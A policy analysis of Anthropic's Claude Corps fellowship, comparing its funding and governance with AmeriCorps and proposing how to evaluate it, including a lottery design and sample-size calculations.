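Claude Corps is weak evidence about how much companies will give. Anthropic committed $150 million though no law required it, and its seven founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, a pledge that could be worth far more. But if unemployment rose from 4.3 to 10 percent, nearly 10 million more Americans would be out of work. Paying each of them $20,000 a year would cost about $194 billion, so five years of payments would cost about as much as Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. DeVaan would be right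 about the money in a disruption that large, however generous the founders were.

Her claim about who defines the duty is different, because no result from Claude Corps could refute it. Anthropic decided that it owed something, how much, and to whom. It chose $85,000 jobs for people starting their careers, while a public debate might have favored 50-year-olds who had lost customer service jobs. Those 50-year-olds would have had no say even if the fellowships went very well.

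One reply is that donors choose their own causes, and a food bank's donors don't need permission from voters. This reply works if Claude Corps is a gift. But Anthropic describes it as part of a responsibility that AI companies have because their technology may disrupt people's lives, and someone who owes a debt doesn't normally decide how much they owe. The fellowship is therefore easier to defend as a contribution that doesn't settle how much AI companies owe.

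### What Anthropic asks of government

Anthropic accepts much of DeVaan's conclusion. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic writes that voluntary action by companies can't replace government rules that apply equally to all of them. One reason is that a company that slows down alone loses business to those that don't. According to the think tank Brookings, Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework.

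Some of its proposals apply whatever happens to jobs. Anthropic wants better government statistics on AI and work, a small government unit to track AI's effects across the economy, and faster systems for paying unemployment benefits. It also wants the government to require AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use their models and what happens to workers. The rest of the Anthropic framework depends on how high unemployment goes:

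| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for more Americans, partly funded with shares in AI companies; payments to people who have to take lower-paid jobs; tax credits for firms that retrain staff and keep them; training grants |
| About 10 percent | Automatic extensions of unemployment benefits; aid for workers in the hardest-hit industries; monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out; rules or incentives that slow job losses |
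| Above any past peak | Long-term income support; possibly new taxes, a universal basic income and public funds that own stakes in AI |

The monthly payments at 10 percent would also go to new workers who have looked for a job for some time without finding one. The payments would help many more people in the same age group as Claude Corps does.

Anthropic is most definite about measures that taxpayers in general would pay for and least definite about taxes on companies like itself. It lists levies on AI use, higher capital gains taxes and taxes on consumption as possible sources of money, but it isn't yet ready to advocate specific policies for the worst scenario. The headline on Huamani's article, which described the company as "taxing itself", therefore somewhat overstated its commitment. Anthropic writes that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" but gives no figure, and DeVaan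 could fairly answer that this means little until someone else sets the share.

Politicians had begun to discuss the question by then, though largely with the companies themselves. Huamani reported that President Trump planned to meet AI executives about "giving back" to the public, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss public ownership of a stake in AI companies. Anthropic also spends money on politics, including $40 million for the advocacy group Public First Action. The companies would have less influence over the decision if government made it, but they would still have some.

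### The $200 million for research

Anthropic's larger pledge, made on June 10, was $200 million for an Economic Futures Research Fund to find out which public policies would help if AI displaces many people. None of the money pays for Claude Corps, and little of it will reach workers directly, apart from those who take part in a trial.

Anthropic gave few details until July 22, when it published *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund would pay for between 7 and 40 projects. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits that have run large field experiments can apply. The topics include retraining, unemployment insurance, long-term basic income and ways to give workers a stake in AI's growth.

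Some of the suggested pilots resemble a public version of Claude Corps. One would pay people to work in schools, libraries, parks or community health, and measure the effects on employment, crime and wellbeing. Another would guarantee jobs to displaced or long-term unemployed workers, in the spirit of the Civilian Conservation Corps, the New Deal program that put unemployed young men to work on public lands.

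The fund partly meets DeVaan's demand for research that AI companies don't control, since outside researchers will do the work. But Anthropic still picks the projects. One suggested topic is which tax, such as one on computing power or corporate profits, would raise public money with the least harm. A researcher who found that a heavy tax on computing power worked best would be recommending a large tax on her own funder. Anthropic wants grantees to publish what they learn at key stages, which should make it harder to suppress such a finding. It would help more if an independent panel chose the projects.

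### Can a company act first?

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Gamboa she hopes others will build on Claude Corps, "whether that's public or private". On this view, the company is running a pilot that a government could later take over or improve. There is precedent in City Year, a youth service charity that started in Boston in 1988 with private money and helped inspire AmeriCorps, which Congress created in 1993.

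The other reply is that government is too slow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his June essay that AI could change completely in the several years Congress may take to act. He thinks even current government efforts are at least a year behind the technology. He was arguing for faster legislation, but the delay is also a reason for a company to start before the law is ready, because a program that Congress passes in 2029 would come too late for a graduate who can't find work in 2026.

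Speed is a good reason for Anthropic to begin, but not for it to make all the important decisions itself. The company could have paid for the program and let a board of nonprofit leaders, young workers and local officials choose the hosts and set the admission rules. That might have taken a few more weeks. Anthropic says workers and unions should help shape its policy proposals, and it could invite them to help shape the fellowship before it designs another round.

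Voluntary programs may also make laws seem less urgent. A senator who opposes a tax on AI could point to Claude Corps as proof that companies already help. Anthropic's call for government action weakens that argument, but other politicians and companies may still use it.

### How AmeriCorps compares

DeVaan's conclusion depends on government doing the job better, or at least more fairly. The obvious comparison is AmeriCorps, which places people with nonprofits, schools, disaster response teams and public agencies, and which CodePath's chief executive had thought of redesigning for AI. The AmeriCorps figures below come from PolicyRisk's *AmeriCorps & National Service Programs*, Volunteer Florida's *FY 2026 AmeriCorps Formula Funding Opportunity* (2026) and the State of Alaska's *2026 Companion Application Information to the RFP*, a guide for grant applicants.

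| | AmeriCorps | Claude Corps |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 75,000 members a year | 1,000 fellows in three cohorts |
| Pay for a full-time year | At least $20,400, plus about $7,395 for education | $85,000 and benefits |
| Main funder's cost per full-time year | Usually up to $25,000, plus the education award | $150,000 |
| Share that local organizations must find | 24 percent at first, rising to 30 percent | None, apart from hosting costs |
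| Who chooses the projects | State commissions and the federal agency | Anthropic and the hosts |

The difference in size is smaller than it looks in the first row. AmeriCorps' *Fiscal Year 2026 Spend Plan* lists $557 million for State and National, its largest grant program. At $25,000 per person, that would pay for about 22,000 people to serve full-time for a year, so many of the 75,000 members probably serve part-time.

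A full-time AmeriCorps member costs the federal government up to about $32,400, including the education award. (Taxpayers may pay more, because local organizations can use some other public money for their share.) For $150 million, the government could support about 4,600 full-time members instead of 1,000 fellows. A food bank that mostly needs people to sort donations and organize volunteers might well prefer four members to one fellow.

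But AmeriCorps keeps its costs down by paying very little. The minimum allowance is $12 an hour for the 1,700 hours of a full-time year, which is hard to live on without savings or help from family. Claude Corps pays enough that almost anyone who gets in can afford to take the job. Anthropic decided alone whether 1,000 good jobs are better than 4,600 poorly paid ones, which is the kind of question DeVaan wants the public to decide.

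A public program could also reach organizations that Claude Corps can't. Ellison told Gamboa that the country needs programs for late adopters of technology, "from nonprofits to governments, to schools". Claude Corps accepts only 501(c)(3) charities as hosts, which rules out most public schools and city agencies. A redesigned AmeriCorps could place people in both, but it would have to pay them much less or get far more money per member from Congress.

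### What a public program answers for

Organizations apply for AmeriCorps grants under published rules. In Alaska, a state commission reviews each application and decides which ones to send to the federal agency. The program's design, including evidence that it works, counts for 50 percent of the score, the organization's ability to run it for 25 percent, and its budget for 25 percent. Of the applicants recommended for competitive State and National grants in 2025, 57 percent had strong evidence and 7 percent were in the weakest of four evidence groups. Claude Corps has no results yet, so it would probably start in the weakest group. It could still win a grant, but it would have to submit an evaluation plan after three years of funding and a finished evaluation after six.

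AmeriCorps also has an inspector general, who investigates waste and fraud in the agency, but that protection depends on funding too. In 2025 the inspector general's office asked for about $9 million and warned that the president's proposed $5.75 million would make meaningful oversight impossible (AmeriCorps OIG, 2025).

The agency's treatment in 2025 is the best argument that public control does not guarantee stability. In April the agency put 85 percent of its paid staff on leave and, nine days later, began ending programs worth nearly $400 million, according to a complaint from the Maryland Attorney General (2025) and other states. Members in the middle of their service had to stop work.

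On June 5 a federal judge reversed much of this by ordering the administration to restore grants and members, but only in the roughly two dozen states that had sued, as Spotlight PA's *Trump admin must restore AmeriCorps programs in Pa., other states that sued* (2025) reported. According to the Washington Times (2025), she ruled that AmeriCorps had to publish its plans and take public comments before making significant changes to its services. She left the staff cuts in place because the states had no standing to challenge them.

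In a second case, 14 nonprofits, a staff union and three participants also sued and won a court order against further cuts (Nonprofit Issues, *MD Court enjoins dismantling of Americorps*). AmeriCorps had restored about $400 million in grants by August 2025 (Banks, 2025, *AmeriCorps Restores $400M In Slashed Grants, Judge Told*). According to the Maryland Attorney General, the White House budget office also agreed to release $184 million it had withheld, after the states added that money to their lawsuit.

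Congress also kept funding the agency. In *Bipartisan House-Senate Appropriations Bill Provides Near-Level Funding for AmeriCorps* (2026), Voices for National Service welcomed a January bill with $1.25 billion for AmeriCorps, more than eight times Anthropic's commitment to Claude Corps. Fortune reported that in July 2026 a federal judge in Boston ruled in a broader case that the administration couldn't use a clause about agency priorities to cut billions of dollars in grants.

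These remedies took months, and a member whose placement ended in April couldn't simply get the lost weeks back. But the states and nonprofits had laws that judges could enforce. If Anthropic decided not to continue Claude Corps, a charity that had hoped for a fellow in 2028 would have no similar case, and current hosts would have only the agreements they signed.

The same freedom lets Anthropic change its plans quickly. It could move the second cohort from January to March without first consulting the public. AmeriCorps might have needed a formal process to make a change that affected its services as much. This flexibility is very useful while the program is new and Anthropic is still learning how to run it. It becomes harder to justify as the program grows, because more people depend on decisions they can't challenge.

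Public programs that already exist can move faster than Amodei's essay might suggest. Voices for National Service reported that a Senate bill directed AmeriCorps to open its competitive grants by January 1, 2026 and try to award them about seven months later. The first Claude Corps fellows were due to arrive at their hosts five months after the program's launch. Creating a new federal program would take much longer.

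### Who pays after the first year

Anthropic tells hosts that it is "fully sponsoring" Claude Corps in its first year. This presumably covers all three cohorts, because they start within a year of one another and $150 million looks like enough for 1,000 fellows. The last fellows will finish in August 2028. Another 1,000 fellows on the same terms would cost another $150 million.

Anthropic hopes to expand the program and may pay for some of the expansion itself. But according to Anthropic's launch post, Social Finance is responsible for building "a longer-term financial vehicle", which could be a fund that collects money from several sources. Social Finance plans to use what it calls innovative financing.

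Its earlier work gives some idea of what that could mean. Google set up the $100 million Google Career Certificates Fund in 2022, with Social Finance as manager. The fund pays nonprofits such as Merit America and Year Up to coach people through Google's online courses and help them find work. Students pay nothing upfront and repay some of the cost only if they get a job paying at least $40,000 a year. Their repayments help fund later students.

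Social Finance has also arranged contracts in which a government pays for results. In Massachusetts, private investors paid upfront for English classes and job placement for immigrants, and the state agreed to repay them based on how well the participants did. If the program failed, investors, not taxpayers, would lose money.

Repayments from fellows couldn't keep Claude Corps going. If each fellow paid $100 a month for five years, the fund would recover $6,000 per fellow, or 4 percent of what it had spent on each. Asking people to return part of their salary would also be odd. A contract based on results is more plausible. A state could, for example, pay when fellows find good jobs or when hosts serve more people. But the state would need an evaluator other than Social Finance, because Social Finance would also be raising the money.

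Employers and states might also share the cost directly. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) describes Raise Us, a partnership of companies, state governments, educators and philanthropists that had secured $500 million by June and hoped to reach $1 billion. Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Bank of America will be among its funders. It plans to support paid service years that prepare high school graduates for AI-related careers, which is close to what Claude Corps does. Claude Corps could seek money from Raise Us or share costs the same way.

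Neither Anthropic nor Social Finance appears to have published how the new vehicle will work. It could make grants or loans, and it may or may not promise investors a return. It is also unclear whether other funders would have a say in choosing fellows, or whether hosts would still have to subscribe to Claude. A subscription requirement would be awkward for a state, because it would be spending public money on a program that requires charities to buy one company's product.

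A state that paid half the cost could reasonably insist on changing that rule and on a vote over which nonprofits get fellows. This would do more to answer DeVaan's objection than a second $150 million from Anthropic, because someone who answers to voters would share control of the program.

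## What evidence would show whether it works

A state considering paying half the cost would first want to know whether Claude Corps works. The partners have promised to find out but have published little about how they will do it.

### What the partners have promised

In its launch post, Anthropic promises to measure rigorously how far hosts "have advanced their missions" and how fellows' skills and career prospects develop, with Social Finance leading the work. Ellison says the Knowledge Network, the research arm CodePath shares with Anthropic, will publish what it learns "cohort by cohort". Its topics will include how best to measure AI skills and what it takes to bring AI into an institution that has never had it.

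As of early December 2026, none of the three partners appears to have published a detailed evaluation plan, a list of measures or any findings. Social Finance's program page describes the placements and the grant but lists no measures.

The Knowledge Network doesn't fill this gap yet. CodePath's *Building in Public*, which introduced the network, sets out two research questions about computer science students: whether they build lasting skills when they learn with AI tools, and whether their use of AI predicts how well they do without it. The answers could improve the fellows' training, but they won't show whether a food bank served more people. The network also gives its most active members early access to findings, and all members sign terms on data sharing and confidentiality. Those terms may suit research in progress, but the results of Claude Corps should be public.

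### Why good survey results would prove little

Almost everyone involved will probably be happy with Claude Corps. Fellows are well paid, hosts get a worker for free, and a host that hopes for another fellow has a reason to give favorable answers in its monthly survey.

Career surveys have a similar problem. Social Finance cites internal Google data in which 70 percent of people who earned a Google Career Certificate reported a positive career impact within six months, such as a raise or a new job. Some of them would have succeeded anyway, since people often take a course when they are already looking for work.

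Before-and-after comparisons can mislead just as badly, though they look more scientific. Suppose a fellow earned $12,000 from a part-time job in her last year of college and earns $60,000 a year after the fellowship. Her income has risen fivefold, but most of her classmates will also have moved into full-time work by then. And because she got through a demanding selection process, she would probably have earned more than they did even without the fellowship.

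Hosts would also show improvement that the fellows may not have caused. Anthropic looks for nonprofits with "a clear appetite for using AI", and every host already has Claude. If a host's staff use it twice as much by the end of the year, much of that increase might have happened without a fellow, because the staff were keen and the models kept getting better.

An evaluation described as rigorous may still lack a comparison group. CFSI, a student fellowship program that has worked with 180 host organizations, reports that "rigorous evaluations show strong results". Its student results come from a skills survey before and after the program and a survey of what graduates did next.

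### Choosing fellows by lottery

A lottery among qualified applicants would deal with most of these problems. For the third cohort, it could work as follows:

1. Anthropic and CodePath run their usual selection process and pass everyone they would be happy to hire.
2. If 1,200 people pass, a computer picks 600 of them at random for the 600 places.
3. The 600 winners meet hosts and start the fellowship, while the other 600 do whatever they would have done anyway.
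4. A year after the fellowship ends, researchers compare the two groups' jobs and pay.

The comparison has to wait until the fellowship ends, because every fellow has a job during it. The lottery also has to take place before applicants are matched with nonprofits, because by the matching stage there may be hardly more finalists than places.

If more people qualify than the program can take, some good applicants have to be turned away, and interviewers probably can't tell the 600th-best applicant from the 601st after 65 minutes of conversation. Some people will still dislike choosing by lottery. The main drawback is that Anthropic would have to take some people it considers slightly weaker. If only 700 applicants were good enough, it could admit the best 500 and hold a lottery among the other 200 for the last 100 places. That would measure the program's effect only on borderline applicants,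 though they may be the people it affects most.

#### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 75 percent of the comparison group have jobs at the follow-up. With 100 people in each group, the smallest difference that a trial could reliably detect is about 17 percentage points:

1. A person either has a job or doesn't, so the variance, a measure of how much people differ, is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.
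2. Dividing by 100 and adding the two groups together gives 0.1875/100 + 0.1875/100 = 0.00375.
3. The square root is 0.061, or 6.1 percentage points. This is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that luck alone tends to produce.
4. Researchers usually want less than a 5 percent chance of mistaking luck for an effect, which requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors. They also want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which adds 0.84. The total is 2.8, and 2.8 × 6.1 is about 17.

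(This treats the two groups as equally varied. Allowing for the fellows' higher employment rate lowers the answer to about 15 points.)

About 92 percent of the fellows would need to have jobs. If the true effect were 5 percentage points, a trial with 100 people per group would have only about a 13 percent chance of detecting it. Critics could then wrongly present a failure to detect it as proof the program had failed.

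With 1,000 people per group, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the smallest detectable difference falls to about 5 points. Claude Corps doesn't have enough places left for a trial that large, because the first 100 fellows have already started and applications are now open only for the third cohort. The realistic option is a lottery for the last 600 places.

The table also includes earnings figures, calculated as 2.8 × $30,000 × √(2/n), where n is the group size. The $30,000 is a guess at the standard deviation of yearly pay.

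| People in each group | Smallest detectable difference in employment | Smallest detectable difference in yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 points | $11,900 |
| 600 | 7 points | $4,800 |
| 1,000 | 5 points | $3,800 |

Earnings would probably be a better main measure than employment, which counts a warehouse job the same as a job building software. A trial with 600 people per group could detect an earnings gain as large as Year Up's, about $8,000 a year, but a trial with 100 per group would probably miss it.

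A small gain in employment wouldn't justify the cost by itself. A 5-percentage-point increase would mean 50 more people in work for $150 million, or $3 million each. If Claude Corps is worth its price, most of the benefit has to come from higher earnings and from what the host nonprofits gain.

Researchers would also need to measure skills. One method, used in Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index*, is to look for 11 behaviors in people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic applied it to 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 and acknowledged that the behaviors it couldn't observe may be among the most important. For example, if a fellow rightly tells her manager not to build something, her chats may not show it. A better test would give both groups the same messy problem from a real charity, let them use any AI they like, and have judges score the results without knowing who had been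 a fellow.

Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants reapply. If many people in the comparison group got into a fourth cohort, the two groups would become more alike and the program would look less effective than it is. Anthropic could ask the comparison group to wait until after the follow-up to reapply, but that would be hard on people who still needed a job.

### Comparing hosts with hosts that are still waiting

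Anthropic moves qualified nonprofits that it can't place fellows with to the next cohort, and these could serve as a comparison group for hosts. If a lottery decided which qualified nonprofits got fellows in March 2027 and which waited until August, researchers could compare the two groups in the months between. Without a lottery, the most enthusiastic nonprofits might get fellows first, and differences between the groups would partly reflect that enthusiasm instead of the fellows' work.

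Hosts still waiting for a fellow would also have Claude, so comparing them with hosts that already have a fellow would show what the fellow adds to the software. That is the most useful thing to know about such an expensive program.

The main weakness of comparing hosts that have fellows with hosts still waiting for them is that the comparison would last only about five months. A fellow who arrives at the end of March might have a prototype by June and a reliable tool by September, just as the waiting hosts get their own fellows. A full year's comparison would require some hosts to wait until spring 2028, which would be fair to ask only if Anthropic had committed to another cohort.

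#### What to count

The main outcome should be the services that hosts deliver. Claude use is a weaker measure, although Anthropic can count it automatically, because it would rise even if a fellow only taught staff to use Claude in ways that didn't improve those services. Time saved is a better measure but still incomplete. Social Finance hopes a caseworker will be able to "move twice as fast", which helps clients only if she sees more of them or does more for each one.

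A food bank could measure how much food reached its pantries and how much spoiled before it got there. A legal aid clinic could count the eligible tenants who got help before their court deadline and those it wrongly turned away. Counting both would stop a clinic from looking good by rushing people through.

Each host would need its own measure, because services as different as meals and eviction cases can't be added together. Hosts already promise in their application to Anthropic to help define "what a good outcome looks like" before the fellow arrives. Each could then name one service figure and report its value for the previous year, so that researchers could later compare the percentage changes. Hosts still waiting for a fellow would have to do this at the same time. Someone outside the program should approve the choices, because a host could pick a figure that was about to rise anyway.

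Service figures also vary a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. A food bank's deliveries depend on donations, harvests and federal aid, so even a good fellow's effect could be hard to distinguish from theirs. Studying groups of similar hosts, such as 40 food banks or 40 legal aid clinics, would help, but the trial might still detect only large effects.

It is easier to check whether the tools last. The six-month mark in the fellows' job ad falls in April 2028 for the first cohort. An outside evaluator could then ask each host to demonstrate its tool and show how many people had used it that month.

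### The results will come late

Full-year results from the first cohort will come too late to guide the last 600 places, and the partners will make most decisions about those places much earlier. CodePath closes applications for the last cohort on January 31, 2027, when the first fellows will have spent only about 12 weeks at their hosts.

Evidence about careers will take longer. A follow-up one year after the fellowship would come in October 2028 for the first cohort and August 2029 for the third. If Anthropic decides in late 2027 whether to continue the program, it will know how the fellowship year went for about 100 fellows but almost nothing about what they did afterward.

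Social Finance's earlier work suggests that even this timetable could slip. Google announced its certificates fund in February 2022, and MDRC's *Can a Remote Sectoral Training Model Foster Inclusive Economic Mobility?* (2024) gave 2025 as the planned date for the evaluators' first findings. Their early report, summarized in Social Finance's *Expanding Access to Tech Careers*, describes who enrolled between 2022 and 2025, how many finished and how their job searches began. Estimates of whether the program raised their earnings are still to come.

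Coen, who evaluates programs for Social Finance, argues in *Learning to Do Better* for quicker feedback, because results that take years arrive too late for many of the people in a program. By August 2027 the partners should know how many fellows have quit, which training sessions failed and how many tools the staff use every week. They can use this information to improve the program for the last 600 fellows, but it won't be enough to decide whether to spend another $150 million.

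Anthropic would probably do better to keep the last cohort's August date and choose those fellows by lottery than to delay the cohort until it has a full year of results. A delay would make 600 people wait longer for a job, and Anthropic would learn only about the first 100 fellows, who have no randomly chosen comparison group. CodePath reviews applications as they arrive, so the partners would need to decide within weeks. If they have already made some offers, they could honor those and fill the remaining places by lottery.

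### Who should do the evaluation

Social Finance also has to attract new funders, and a finding of no effect would make that harder. It could produce a flattering report without falsifying anything by choosing which results to emphasize. If a program has no effect and evaluators test 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5 percent significance level, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

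Choosing the measures in advance is the best protection against selective reporting. Before the last cohort starts, the partners could post the main outcomes, follow-up dates and method of analysis in a public registry, such as the American Economic Association's registry for randomized trials, so that anyone could check the final report against the plan. Anthropic should also write down what result would lead it to shrink or end the program, which it doesn't appear to have done.

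Outside analysts would also help, and Social Finance has used them before. MDRC, the research organization behind the WorkAdvance findings, is evaluating the Google fund. According to MDRC's *Google's Career Certificates Initiative*, the evaluation will use data on learners as they enter the study, a survey, and administrative records of earnings. Social Finance also hired MDRC to study its $50 million UP Fund, which pays for job training, with funding from the Strada Education Network.

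Researchers have studied how participants in public service programs fare. The Do Good Institute (2026) at the University of Maryland published its first results on members of the state's service-year program, and WestEd's *Evaluation of California's College Corps* covers students' job prospects as well as their education. None of the Claude Corps partners appears to have named an outside evaluator. If they hire one, the contract should let the evaluator publish without their approval.

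Other researchers should also be able to check the analysis. Publishing the data is harder here than in a large program, because anyone could identify the AI fellow at a reef charity in Key Largo. The evaluators could publish their code and summary tables and share individual records only with researchers who agree to protect them.

None of this would cost much compared with the program. Four surveys of 1,200 people, at $100 per response, would cost $480,000. Even if the analysts and wage records cost five times that, the total would be about $2.9 million, less than 2 percent of what Anthropic has committed.
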